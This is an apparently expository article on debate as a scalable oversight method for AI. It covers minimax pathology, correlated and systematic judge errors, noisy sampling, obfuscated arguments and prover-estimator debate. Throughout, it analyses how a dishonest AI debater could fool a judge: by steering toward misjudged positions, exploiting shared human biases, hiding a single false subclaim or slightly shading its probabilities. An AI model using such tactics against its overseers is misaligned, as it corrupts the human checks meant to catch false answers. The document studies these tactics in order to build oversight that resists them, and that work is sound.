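Researchers studying game-playing programs encountered this problem around 1980. A chess program cannot search to the end of the game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead and estimates who is winning in each position it reaches. It then works backwards using the minimax rule, which assumes one player picks the highest score and the other the lowest. The estimate corresponds to the judge's score in a truncated debate, and the search depth to the number of statements before the cut.

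Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that searching deeper can make the choice of move worse. He studied regular trees in which the estimates have independent errors and every position that calls for a real choice has $m$ moves leading to one winner and $n$ leading to the other. For almost every pattern of errors, and for all but finitely many values of $m$ and $n$, the chance of choosing a correct move tends to $m/(m+n)$ as the search gets deeper, which is no better than choosing at random. This happens because all the moves become increasingly likely to receive the same score, so the program has to guess.

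The effect disappears if the search reaches the end of the game, where there is nothing left to estimate. A program can therefore get steadily worse as it searches deeper and then become perfect at the last step.

Nau (1983) later compared two games that differ only in how the board is set up, in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*. Both start with a board of squares marked +1 or −1. The players take turns cutting the board into equal strips and keeping one, until a single square is left and decides the winner. In P-games, the squares' values are independent, while in N-games each square's value depends on a running total along the moves that lead to it, so positions reached by similar moves tend to have similar values. The program estimated a position's value from its share of favourable squares.

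Nau simulated 3,200 games for each setting and recorded how often the program preferred a winning move to a losing one. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for games lasting six moves:

| Moves searched | P-games, two options per move | P-games, five options per move | N-games, five options per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.9% | 63.7% | 97.2% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 61.2% | 99.0% |
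| 3 | 82.5% | 60.2% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 83.3% | 57.7% | 99.9% |

Deeper search made decisions worse only in the P-games with many options. It helped in all the N-games, where a player in a strong position usually has several strong moves. The two debate trees differ in the same way. One misjudged position does little harm when Bob can attack the consequences of a false answer in many ways, but it can do more when the answer rests on a single hidden mistake, because Bob may then have only one good reply at every turn.

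A debater with enough possible closing statements will probably find one that fools the judge. Suppose each closing statement has at least a 1% chance of winning over the judge, independently of the others and whatever the truth. A debater with 1,000 closing statements then has at least one that works with probability 99.996%. The opponent, who speaks just before, needs a statement after which none of the 1,000 would work. If the opponent also has 1,000 statements to choose from, the chance that any of them achieves this is only about 4%, so the last speaker nearly always wins, even when defending a false answer.

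With 200 options per turn, the result reverses. The last speaker then has a working closing statement only 87% of the time, and the opponent can almost certainly find a statement that leaves the last speaker without one. Nau's theorem gives the critical error rate $w$ for $b$ options per turn. If errors are independent, $w$ satisfies $(1-w)^b=w$. For an error rate of 1%, the result switches at about 460 options. A debater writing ordinary sentences has far more than 460 options, but many are paraphrases that the judge would treat alike, so the number of independent attempts is much smaller and hard to measure.

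Pearl (1981), in *Heuristic Search Theory*, reviewed two arguments that had persuaded people that searching deeper must improve decisions. The first was that a search combines many estimates, which should average out the noise. The second was that positions near the end of a game are easier to assess. Pearl rejected the first argument because minimax picks out the highest and lowest estimates and uses them as if they were correct, instead of averaging them.

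Suppose Alice is choosing between moves A and B, and Bob has two replies to each. Her estimated chances of having a winning position after his replies are 0.3 and 0.4 if she plays A, and 0.2 and 0.9 if she plays B. Minimax selects A because its lower chance is 0.3, while B's is 0.2. But if Bob knows which positions are winning, Alice needs a winning position after both replies. If the chances are independent, the probability of this is $0.3\times0.4=0.12$ for A and $0.2\times0.9=0.18$ for B, so she should choose B.

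Pearl also saw an argument for minimax. If Bob knows no more than Alice, he will choose the reply with the lower estimate, and Alice will do better with A. In Nau's simulations, multiplying probabilities removed the pathology and gave better decisions than minimax in P-games. But in a tournament of 3,200 games, a player using this method won only slightly more often than one using minimax.

Unlike in these games, the judge's estimate in a truncated debate is final, so a debater wins by reaching a position that the judge misjudges in their favor. A chess program that misjudges a position still has to play on, and may lose because of the mistake. The judge also cannot correct for the error by multiplying probabilities, because in an ordinary debate the judge sees only one path and not the other replies Bob could have made.

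Debate therefore has to rely on Pearl's other argument, that later positions are easier to judge. This is plausible because a dispute about a library version is easier to settle than one about a whole software change. But the judge's accuracy has to improve fast enough to prevent pathology. According to Nau, Pearl later showed that for one class of games, this requires the error in the estimates to fall by more than half with each additional move.

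Zuckerman and colleagues note that in popular games such as chess and checkers, programs that search deeper almost always play better. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) considered which factors determine whether searching deeper helps, including the number of options per move and the similarity of neighbouring positions.

Early endings also help. Pearl found that pathology disappears if some lines of play end early at random. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports that searching deeper no longer does harm once every position's chance of ending the game passes a threshold. A debate has such endings when the judge can settle a claim for certain before the length limit, for instance by looking up a passport's expiry date. Ending the debate because the judge feels confident would not have the same effect, since the claim might not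 be settled.

The error model also matters. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) gives positions real-valued scores instead of marking each as won or lost, and reports that modelling the error appropriately on this scale is enough to remove the pathology. This fits the bound proved earlier, under which a judge who is slightly off everywhere can mislead only when the margin is small, so the danger comes from a judge who is usually right but occasionally completely wrong.

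### Errors that are not scattered at random

In the broad tree, where every reply refutes Alice, misjudging a small share of the final positions can guarantee her a win if the errors fall in the right places. She needs one winning move for each reply Bob might make. Bob has three replies on each of four turns, so 81 misjudged positions are enough, or 1.2% of the 6,561 final positions. The tree looks almost perfectly safe when errors are independent because they rarely fall in those places, and at about this rate they give her a negligible chance of winning. With five turns each, misjudging 0.4% of the final positions would be enough to guarantee her a win.

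Human errors follow habits of thought that debaters can learn, so they are neither random nor chosen by an adversary. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, describes human biases as highly correlated over time and between judges. AI judges may not be more varied. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights, data and training could make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of different people.

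Correlation between the judge's errors can lower or raise Alice's chance of winning. Suppose that, in the fragile tree, the errors come in blocks, so that each of Alice's opening moves leads either to 27 misjudged positions or to none. If each block has a 1% chance of being bad, she wins 3% of the time, instead of 56% with independent errors. But if the judge always accepts a certain kind of false statistic, and Alice can work one into any argument, she wins every time. We can't tell these cases apart from the judge's average error rate.

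If the errors were fresh, the protocol could ask the judge again and take a majority vote. With persistent errors, it has to ask different questions whose answers do not depend on the same mistake. This is the approach in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 proposal by Irving. He assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, measured against some distribution $\mu$, and that nobody knows which questions they are. (The $\varepsilon$ here is a share of questions, not the size of an error in a score.)

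Irving then gives Bob the power to reject some of the judge's answers:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions as unreliable.
2. The rule may mark at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions drawn from $\mu$.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every possible set of errors of this size. Suppose $\mu$ gives equal weight to 1,000 questions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2%, so Bob may replace two answers. If Alice's argument needs all three of its answers to be "yes", Bob can defeat it by replacing one. If it needs only a majority of five answers to be "yes", and the judge would say "yes" to all five, Bob would have to replace three. This gives Alice a reason to find several separate grounds for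 her claim.

Alice can lose even when her claim is true, if it lacks a sufficiently robust argument. A developer can test for this by running a second debate in which she defends the opposite claim. If she loses that one too, a small set of errors by the judge could decide the question either way, and the protocol should report uncertainty instead of an answer.

In the two debate trees, this rule stops Alice from winning with a false answer by steering to a misjudged position, because Bob can mark that position and correct the verdict. But the rule can also prevent a true answer from winning. If Alice has only one sound reply to each challenge, Bob can win by replacing the verdict on a single final position, and her true answer is returned as uncertain. If all her moves are sound, he needs to replace 81 verdicts, but a limit of 1% allows him only 65, so her true answer still wins.

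### What the error budget leaves open

The guarantee depends on the distribution $\mu$, and neither of Irving's two candidates is satisfactory. One is the distribution of questions that people normally face. Suppose there are 10,000 such questions and the judge is wrong on 60 of them, all about one obscure point of tax law. The error rate is 0.6%, which is within a limit of 1%. But trained debaters might steer every debate to those 60 questions, and then the judge would always be wrong.

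The other candidate is the distribution of questions that trained debaters ask the judge. A developer can observe this distribution, so it is easy to sample from. But the developer still has to assume that people answer nearly all of these questions correctly, and the questions may be strange ones that nobody has studied.

A related problem is how to choose $\varepsilon$. A commenter on Irving's post asked how to measure the error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows. One reply suggested giving a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and comparing their answers with the ordinary judge's. This works only if $\mu$ is known, and it will miss mistakes that the experts share. The other suggestion was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. That would set the limit by how much caution a developer can tolerate,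 which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

The same commenter gave an example in which even a tiny $\varepsilon$ prevents Alice from relying on the judge. The example replaces the human judge with an oracle that reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Bob can mark every question that bears on that program. These are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so he stays within his limit, and Alice can win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. A narrow question about one contract or one piece of code might have the same problem. Arguments on such questions would need to draw on many unrelated judgements, and there may not be enough of them.

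Running the protocol is also difficult, because Bob's rule covers every question the judge might face and is far too large to write down. Irving's solution adapts the idea of questioning a separate copy of a debater. The protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the question is set and before the debate begins. Anyone who needs to know whether a question is marked asks Cliff, then restores him to his saved state so that he cannot adapt to the debate. The protocol checks that Cliff keeps within the limit by sampling questions from $\mu$ and counting how many he marks. If the limit is 1% and he marks 3%, a sample of 300 questions will contain about nine marked ones instead of three.

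Cliff would have to work out in advance where every possible line of argument might reach an unreliable judgement. Irving suggests building Cliff's rule step by step as the debate moves down the tree, but does not know how. Different branches may involve overlapping questions for the judge, so the protocol cannot simply divide the limit among the branches.

The result for unlimited debaters may also weaken when computing power is limited, because Bob could then mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, and the judge's real errors might follow no simple pattern. Irving expects some meaningful result to survive, but says he is not confident. *Computational Complexity Theory* still lists as an open problem whether the estimator, who plays Bob's part in prover-estimator debate, can block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

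Some human errors cannot be corrected by any stopping rule. In an online comment, Irving compares debate with the enormous computation it replaces, in which someone follows every branch and consults people throughout. If human bias would lead even that full computation to an unsafe answer, a debate that reproduces its result will be unsafe too. He is particularly concerned about using scalable oversight for automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes. A judge who shares that optimism may approve a flawed scheme at every level of the debate tree, and a longer debate would not correct the error.

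## Can asking a noisy judge repeatedly make a single check reliable?

In the million-gate debate, the judge settles the dispute by reading 23 bits. If each reading is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the judge makes at least one mistake with probability $1-0.99^{23}$, or about 21%. The verdict is wrong at most that often, because some mistakes don't change it.

To reduce this risk, the judge can read each bit several times and take the majority answer. With five readings, that answer is wrong only if at least three readings are wrong, which happens about once in 100,000 cases.

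| Readings per bit | Total readings | Chance of a wrong bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 21% |
| 3 | 69 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 115 | 0.02% |
| 7 | 161 | 0.0008% |

The same 115 readings help much less if the judge uses them to run five complete debates and takes the majority of the five verdicts. Each verdict can be wrong 21% of the time, so the majority can still be wrong about 6% of the time. One wrong reading can make a whole debate's verdict wrong, so it is better to correct the reading before it affects the verdict.

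These figures hold only for fresh errors. A judge who misunderstands Alice's notation will probably misread the same bit all five times.

### Noisy decision trees

*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) studies how much repetition a longer procedure needs. It considers decision trees, in which each question depends on the answers so far. The judge in the circuit debate follows such a tree, since the number Bob wrote determines which gate the judge looks at.

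If errors are independent and each answer is correct with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, a tree that asks $d$ questions without noise can keep its total chance of failure below $Q$ by repeating each question on the order of $\log(d/Q)$ times. The number of repetitions grows slowly with $d$. For example, with a 1% error rate, eleven readings per bit keep the chance of any wrong bit below 0.05% in a procedure that reads a million bits.

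The judge's accuracy may vary from question to question, as long as it never falls below $p$. But the number of readings needed grows rapidly as $p$ approaches one half. A judge who is wrong 40% of the time would need around 450 readings per bit to be as reliable as a judge who is wrong 1% of the time and takes five.

Some problems need less repetition than this. Without noise, a judge can need $N$ lookups to find out whether any of $N$ footnotes is bad, and the same number to find out whether the number of bad footnotes is odd. Feige and colleagues proved that with noise, the first question still needs only a constant multiple of $N$ lookups, while the second needs on the order of $N\log N$. The second needs more because a single undetected error changes whether the count is odd, so every lookup has to be reliable. Evans and Pippenger (1996), in *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees*,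 showed that the second question needs this many lookups for the average input as well as the worst one.

A sports tournament shows how a procedure can avoid the extra factor. To find the best of 64 teams, each pair can play one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on up to eleven in the final. That takes 177 games, compared with 693 if every match had eleven. It takes fewer because only the later rounds, which have few matches, use long series. If the best team loses any given game 1% of the time, it fails to win the tournament only about 1.03% of the time, because nearly all the risk is in the first round.

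The 1994 results establish how the number of questions grows, but their constants are loose. *Noisy Computing of the Threshold Function* (2024) studies procedures that decide whether at least $k$ of $n$ inputs are 1. In one case where answers are wrong a third of the time, it puts the optimum at about $2.5\,n\log n$ questions, while the earlier bounds allowed anything from $0.05\,n\log n$ to $434\,n\log n$.

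### When people disagree

Majority voting works when there is a correct answer that the judge usually gives. But on many questions, people disagree. The 2023 model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues can represent such disagreement by treating each random answer as the answer of a randomly drawn person. Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. One step is to judge whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, and perhaps three quarters of people would say it does.

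The whole review is then a random procedure, since drawing different people could change which studies are included. Alice's claim counts as true if the procedure outputs "yes" more than two thirds of the time, and false if it does so less than one third of the time.

Ordinary cross-examination fails here. Suppose a procedure asks ten questions on which opinion is evenly split, and outputs "yes" only if all ten answers are "yes". This happens once in 1,024 runs. But Alice could write down ten yeses, and Bob could not call any of them wrong, because half of all people would give that answer. The protocol therefore has to stop Alice from choosing the answers herself. It does so one step at a time:

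1. Alice states the probability that the step's result is 1, given the earlier results it depends on.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The numbers come from separate copies of the debaters, so neither can depend on the other.
3. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops the whole part. The result is 1 if the remainder is at most Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob either accepts the step or stops the debate.
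5. If he stops it, the judge samples that step many times and compares the share of 1s with Alice's probability. Bob wins if the difference reaches a set tolerance, and Alice wins if it doesn't.
6. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides it.

Suppose Alice says that 75% of people would find the caffeine study flawed. If the two numbers are 0.83 and 0.46, their sum is 1.29, and dropping the 1 leaves 0.29. This is below 0.75, so the debate continues as if a person had called the study flawed. The remainder is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is, so an honest debater can keep the draw fair without trusting the other.

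Bob sees the result before he decides whether to stop, but this doesn't help him cheat. If Alice's probability is accurate and he stops because the draw went against him, there is at least a 98% chance that the judge's sample will confirm her figure and he will lose.

Since Bob can stop only once, the judge does all the sampling at a single step. This takes the tournament's economy to its limit.

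The protocol also works when Alice has to plan the review. She writes down the plan and a justification for each part, and the procedure checks the justifications before carrying out the plan.

### The Lipschitz condition

Distinguishing 75% from 75.001% would take an impractically large sample of people, so Alice can always misstate her probabilities slightly without being detected. The proof therefore needs a limit on how much small misstatements at many steps can change the final result.

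Let $M^{O}(x)$ be the output of procedure $M$ on question $x$ when judge $O$ answers its queries. The procedure is $K$-Lipschitz at $O$ if, for every question $x$ and every other judge $O'$,

$$\left|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right|\;\le\;K\,\max_{z}\left|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\right|,$$

where $z$ ranges over everything the procedure could ask. (The paper has a strict inequality, which fails when the two judges are identical.) In other words, if no answer's probability changes by more than $\delta$, the probability of the final output changes by at most $K\delta$.

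A procedure that picks one of 1,000 questions at random and outputs the judge's answer has $K=1$, because changing the probability of every answer by 0.1 percentage points changes the output's probability by at most 0.1 points. At the other extreme, the errors from each step of a long procedure might add up, so $K$ can be proportional to the number of steps, $T$.

### What one check costs

The protocol sets $d$ to $150K$, rounded up. When Bob stops the debate, the judge draws

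$$r = 192\,d^2\ln 100$$

samples and rejects Alice's probability if it is off by $1/(4d)$ or more. The paper writes "log", but the proof's error bound of 2% comes out exactly when the logarithm is natural. With $K=1$, $d$ is 150, so the tolerance is 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points, and the judge needs about 19.9 million samples.

| $K$ | Tolerance | Samples of the disputed step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/600 | 20 million |
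| 10 | 1/6,000 | 2 billion |
| 100 | 1/60,000 | 199 billion |

The cost grows with $K^2$ because halving the tolerance takes four times as many samples.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when her claim is true, and that a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 when it is false. The bound for a true claim starts from 2/3, the least often that the procedure outputs "yes". It loses 1/150 to small errors in Alice's probabilities and then a fiftieth of what remains, twice, to larger sampling mistakes by Alice or the judge:

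$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{150}\right)\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^2\approx 0.634.$$

For a false claim, the corresponding sum is $\tfrac13+\tfrac1{150}+\tfrac1{25}+\tfrac1{50}$, which equals 2/5. The 1/150 covers shading too slight for Bob to catch, and the last two terms cover sampling mistakes.

A 60% chance of the right verdict is too low for most purposes. With only these guarantees, reducing the error to 1% requires taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates. If Bob stops all of them, the judge has to give 2.6 billion answers.

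Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound for this kind of sampling, gives the same 98% reliability with a sixth as many samples, or 3.3 million. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. This version generates the random draws itself instead of asking the debaters for numbers. Its constants also differ, and the 2023 paper advises readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt. According to the project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the computer-checked proof covers the protocol's correctness but measures running time only by counting questions to the judge.

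The judge can sometimes avoid most of the sampling. If the "random person" always comes from the same panel of 1,000 people who never change their minds, asking each of them once gives the exact share.

The number of samples doesn't depend on $T$. If $K=1$, debate needs 20 million samples whether the procedure consults people a million times or a trillion times. A developer could instead run the procedure directly, with people answering every question. Compared with that, debate takes 20 times as many human answers for the shorter procedure, but 50,000 times fewer for the longer one. In general, debate saves human effort on long procedures only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

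The honest debaters do far more work than the judge. In the proof, an honest Alice estimates each probability by simulating human answers. With $K=1$ and a million steps, she needs about 80 million simulated answers per step. A language model might state the probability without simulating anyone, but the proof assumes that her estimates are within 1/1,200, or 0.08 percentage points, of the true probability. If she says 75% at a single step where the true probability is 74%, Bob can stop the debate there and will almost certainly win, even though the overall claim she is defending is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict people, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

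### A procedure that amplifies small errors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the need for the Lipschitz condition with two summaries of the same survey, the average and the parity. Small errors in people's answers hardly affect the average but can make the parity wrong.

Suppose a procedure asks 1,000 questions to which everybody answers "no", and then outputs 1 if the number of yeses is odd. The number is always zero, so the output is always 0. Alice claims that it is 1. At each step, she states a probability of 0.1% for "yes" when the truth is 0%. If the protocol used the tolerance for $K=1$, the judge would let this pass, because 0.1% is less than 1/600. Over 1,000 steps, the random draws produce one "yes" on average, and the number of yeses is odd with probability

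$$\frac{1-(1-0.002)^{1000}}{2}\approx 43\%.$$

Alice would therefore win 43% of debates about a claim that is certainly false, which is more than the theorem allows. The same shading would change the average answer by only 0.1 percentage points.

The correct value for this procedure is $K=1{,}000$. The tolerance then shrinks to 1/600,000, which stops the cheating, but the judge needs 20 trillion samples to check one step of a procedure with only 1,000 questions.

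Majority voting within the procedure can reduce $K$. Suppose the procedure asks five people each question and uses the majority answer. If each person has a 0.1% chance of a stray "yes", a majority says "yes" only once in 100 million cases. In this example, $K$ falls from 1,000 to about 9, and the number of samples falls by a factor of roughly 12,000. This works because people agree on the answers. If opinion were evenly split, a small shift in opinion would change the chance of a majority "yes" more than the chance of one person saying "yes".

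### A bias that most people share

The protocol checks Alice's probabilities against what people would say, so it is only as accurate as people are on average. Suppose the caffeine study is flawed, but only 20% of people can see the flaw. Alice says that 20% would call the study flawed. Bob, who knows about the flaw, stops the debate, and the judge collects 20 million answers. About 20% of them are "flawed", so Bob loses.

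Voting increases the error rate when most people are wrong. One randomly drawn person is wrong about the study 80% of the time, a majority vote of five is wrong 94% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven 99%. The results on noisy decision trees do not apply here because they assume that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

Even a small error shared across readings limits how much repetition can help. Suppose 0.9 percentage points of the judge's 1% error rate in the circuit debate come from fresh errors, and the other 0.1 points from bits the judge always misreads. Five readings per bit nearly eliminate the fresh errors. But if each of the 23 bits has a 0.1% chance of being one the judge always misreads, the chance of at least one wrong bit cannot fall below 2.3%. A developer who assumed all the errors were fresh would expect 0.02%, about a hundred times too low. Because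 debaters learn to seek out shared errors, the true figure could be much higher than 2.3%.

The Lipschitz condition does not help here, because it limits the effect of small changes in the answers, and a shared bias can change an answer completely. For example, a procedure that asks 1,000 questions but outputs only the answer to the first has $K=1$, yet it is wrong whenever people are wrong about that question. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, rule out such procedures by requiring that the output stay the same if a small share of the answers change in any way. To achieve this, they suggest asking several people and taking the majority, or rephrasing the question. Rephrasing can help with a persistent error if the wording causes it, but not if people hold the same false belief regardless of the wording.

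In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as future work the biases that debaters could exploit. In the paper, they ask whether debate can still work if the judge is always wrong about a limited set of questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the 2025 proposal that lets Bob override some answers, is one attempt to make debate work with such a judge. Li and colleagues represent human judgement as a fixed function that returns the same 0 or 1 every time it is given the same question. Asking this judge again can't correct a wrong answer, so any protection has to come from how the argument combines its subclaims.

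## What if the honest debater cannot tell which branch holds the error?

When Alice's claim is false, at least one of her subclaims is too. If Bob picks a true one instead, everything she says from then on can be true, and she wins with a wrong answer even if the judge never errs. A verdict on one branch is good evidence about the whole tree only if Bob would have found a false branch had there been one, as he always could in the prime-counting and circuit debates.

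Suppose Alice's answer depends on 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and Bob cannot tell which. If he picks one at random, he finds the false one 1% of the time. If Alice hides one false subclaim among 100 at each of three levels, he reaches the false claim at the bottom in one debate in a million. A developer would have to run about three million debates for a 95% chance of seeing Alice lose once, and training would reward her for all the others.

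### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems. The judges had passed a reasoning test, but each had missed at least one easy physics question. After fixing several weaknesses in the rules, such as vague wording, the researchers found that a dishonest debater could often create an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

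The simplest recipe uses elementary logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim F, so she picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has an even chance of being true. Her argument has two steps:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these steps is false: the first if A is false, or the second if A is true. In logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true. Bob can't tell which step to attack without settling A. Alice can split each step again in a similar way, using new statements that neither debater can settle. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 steps, one of which is false.

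In the physics debates about icebergs, trains on circular tracks and balls on strings, the dishonest debater used ordinary statements instead. They looked for a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer was right, had about an even chance of being true if it was wrong, and sounded like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, they were either defending a true claim or had collected enough false premises to support their answer.

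Another example concerns RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits whose prime factors are not publicly known. A quick test shows that it has factors, but Alice says it has none. She picks a number X and claims the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if Bob could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest argument (a proof that the test works) looks so different from Alice's. They could not find such a difference in the physics debates.

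The honest arguments were also long and easy to upset. The researchers wrote out two of them, and less than half of each tree already contained about 30 claims. At the tips, the debaters disagreed at most over whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. A commenter suggested separately debating whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and that this experience is hard to turn into an argument for a layperson.

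Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. In complexity terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can settle only questions in MA rather than everything in PSPACE. MA contains the questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time using random numbers.

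The 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid obfuscation by having Alice write out the whole argument, but that can be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI can become far too long to write down when every step has to be simple enough for a person to judge.

### Bob states probabilities instead of choosing a branch

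Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the error. He only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice chooses which one to pursue. They therefore call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. In the full paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no with that probability, and Alice gets a small opening reward if it matches her answer.
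2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice divides the current claim into subclaims.
4. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims, which also gives an estimate for each subclaim on its own.
5. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it would make the current claim true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", her reward is this result minus Bob's earlier estimate. If she said "too high", it is the reverse, and if she said "about right", it is zero.
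6. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
7. After the last division, the judge decides the remaining claim, and the verdict replaces the drawn result in step 5.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards count for more in each round, by a fixed factor.

Step 5 penalises Bob for contradicting himself. Suppose he says there is a 30% chance that most of five studies support a drug, and Alice says this is too low. If he then gives each study an independent 90% chance of supporting it, his own numbers imply a 99% chance that most do. Alice's average reward is then 0.69 times the round's weight.

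### Why hiding one error stops paying

Consider again the false claim with 100 subclaims, one of which is false. Bob knows that the claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%. After Alice divides it, he says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This makes each subclaim 99% likely to be true, and the result drawn in step 5 is always "false", which agrees with his first estimate. Alice now picks a subclaim. If neither debater knows where the error is, her rewards when the judge decides that subclaim are:

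| Alice says that 99% is | Subclaim is true (99% of cases) | Subclaim is false (1% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| too low | +0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| too high | −0.01 | +0.99 | 0 |
| about right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Bob had to pick the false subclaim himself, Alice would win 99% of these debates. When he gives probability estimates instead, she gains nothing on average, because she can gain only by knowing something about the error's location that his estimates leave out. Hiding the error again one level down doesn't help her, since Bob can raise his estimates to 99.99%.

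The general version of this idea is computational indistinguishability. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims, $z'$ a set of answers drawn from Bob's probabilities $h(x)$ on question $x$, and $f$ a test that Alice could carry out cheaply, with results between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every such test,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,z,h(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,z',h(x))\big]\Big|<\delta,$$

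where the averages are over questions and random draws. Alice's choice of branch and her "too low" or "too high" are tests of this kind, so she can gain only a small multiple of $\delta$ per round from Bob's mistakes.

The proof constructs Bob's probabilities by repeated correction, starting with all combinations of answers equally likely. As long as some test can tell these probabilities apart from the truth, another correction shifts them in the direction the test indicates. With $q$ subclaims, no such test remains after on the order of $2^q/\delta^2$ corrections. The tests use Alice's own abilities, so the finished Bob must be able to use those abilities too.

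The protocol needs debaters with similar knowledge. If Alice knew where the false subclaim was and Bob did not, she could pick a true one, say "too low", and gain 0.01 every time. When a commenter asked about this case, Irving replied that the paper assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. A stronger or very different Alice might steer the debate into arguments that Bob can't handle.

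### Why a true answer needs a stable argument

A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a true claim. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, and he again says that exactly one is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true. Each estimate is off by only 0.01, but together they make a true conclusion seem certain to be false. Honest Alice can see that every estimate is too low, but she gains very little by saying so.

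Stability rules out such arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon>0$ and every way of drawing answers $z'$ to the subclaims,

$$\Pr[z'_i\ne z_i]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every subclaim } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{the conclusion is wrong}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

An error in the subclaims can grow by at most a factor of $\rho$ when it reaches the conclusion, even if Bob coordinates the errors to do as much harm as possible. Mathematicians call $\rho$ the fractional block sensitivity.

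| The conclusion holds if | True subclaims | Errors needed to overturn it | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 100 subclaims are true | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| more than half of 12 studies support a drug | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| more than half of 100 subclaims are true | 100 | 50 | 2 |

In the second row, Bob does best by picking two of the eight supporting studies at random and calling them wrong. He then calls each study wrong with probability 25%, and the conclusion is always wrong, so $\rho=1/0.25=4$.

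The original 2025 theorem used a condition with two parameters, $(\varepsilon,\rho)$-stability. The condition set a size of error, $\varepsilon$, that the argument had to withstand, and used each subclaim's probability given the answers to earlier subclaims. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the theorem and uses the definition above, which covers errors of every size with the single parameter $\rho$. The name $(\varepsilon,\rho)$-stability is still used for the general idea.

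In the corrected protocol, the weight of the reward grows by a factor of $\rho$ each round. For $\rho=4$ and two divisions, the weights are 1/64 for the opening reward, 1/16 and 1/4 for the two divisions, and 1 for the judge's verdict. Suppose the correct answer is yes, Alice says so, and Bob says 20%. His error of 0.8 reduces Alice's average opening reward by $0.8/64=0.0125$. He then has to admit the truth at some point or leave it to the judge:

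| When the truth comes out | Bob's error on the current claim | Weight | Alice gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 0.8 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| Second division | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| Judge's verdict | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Because the argument is stable, Bob can shrink his error by at most a factor of four each time without contradicting himself. The growing weights cancel this reduction, so he always loses 0.05 for a lie that gained him 0.0125.

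Without stability, Bob can be dishonest and never contradict himself. If each claim depends on 100 subclaims and the weights stay the same, he can start by saying 0%, then reduce his error to 0.01 and then to 0.0001. Honest Alice ends up with 0.0001 instead of the 1/64 she would get from an honest Bob.

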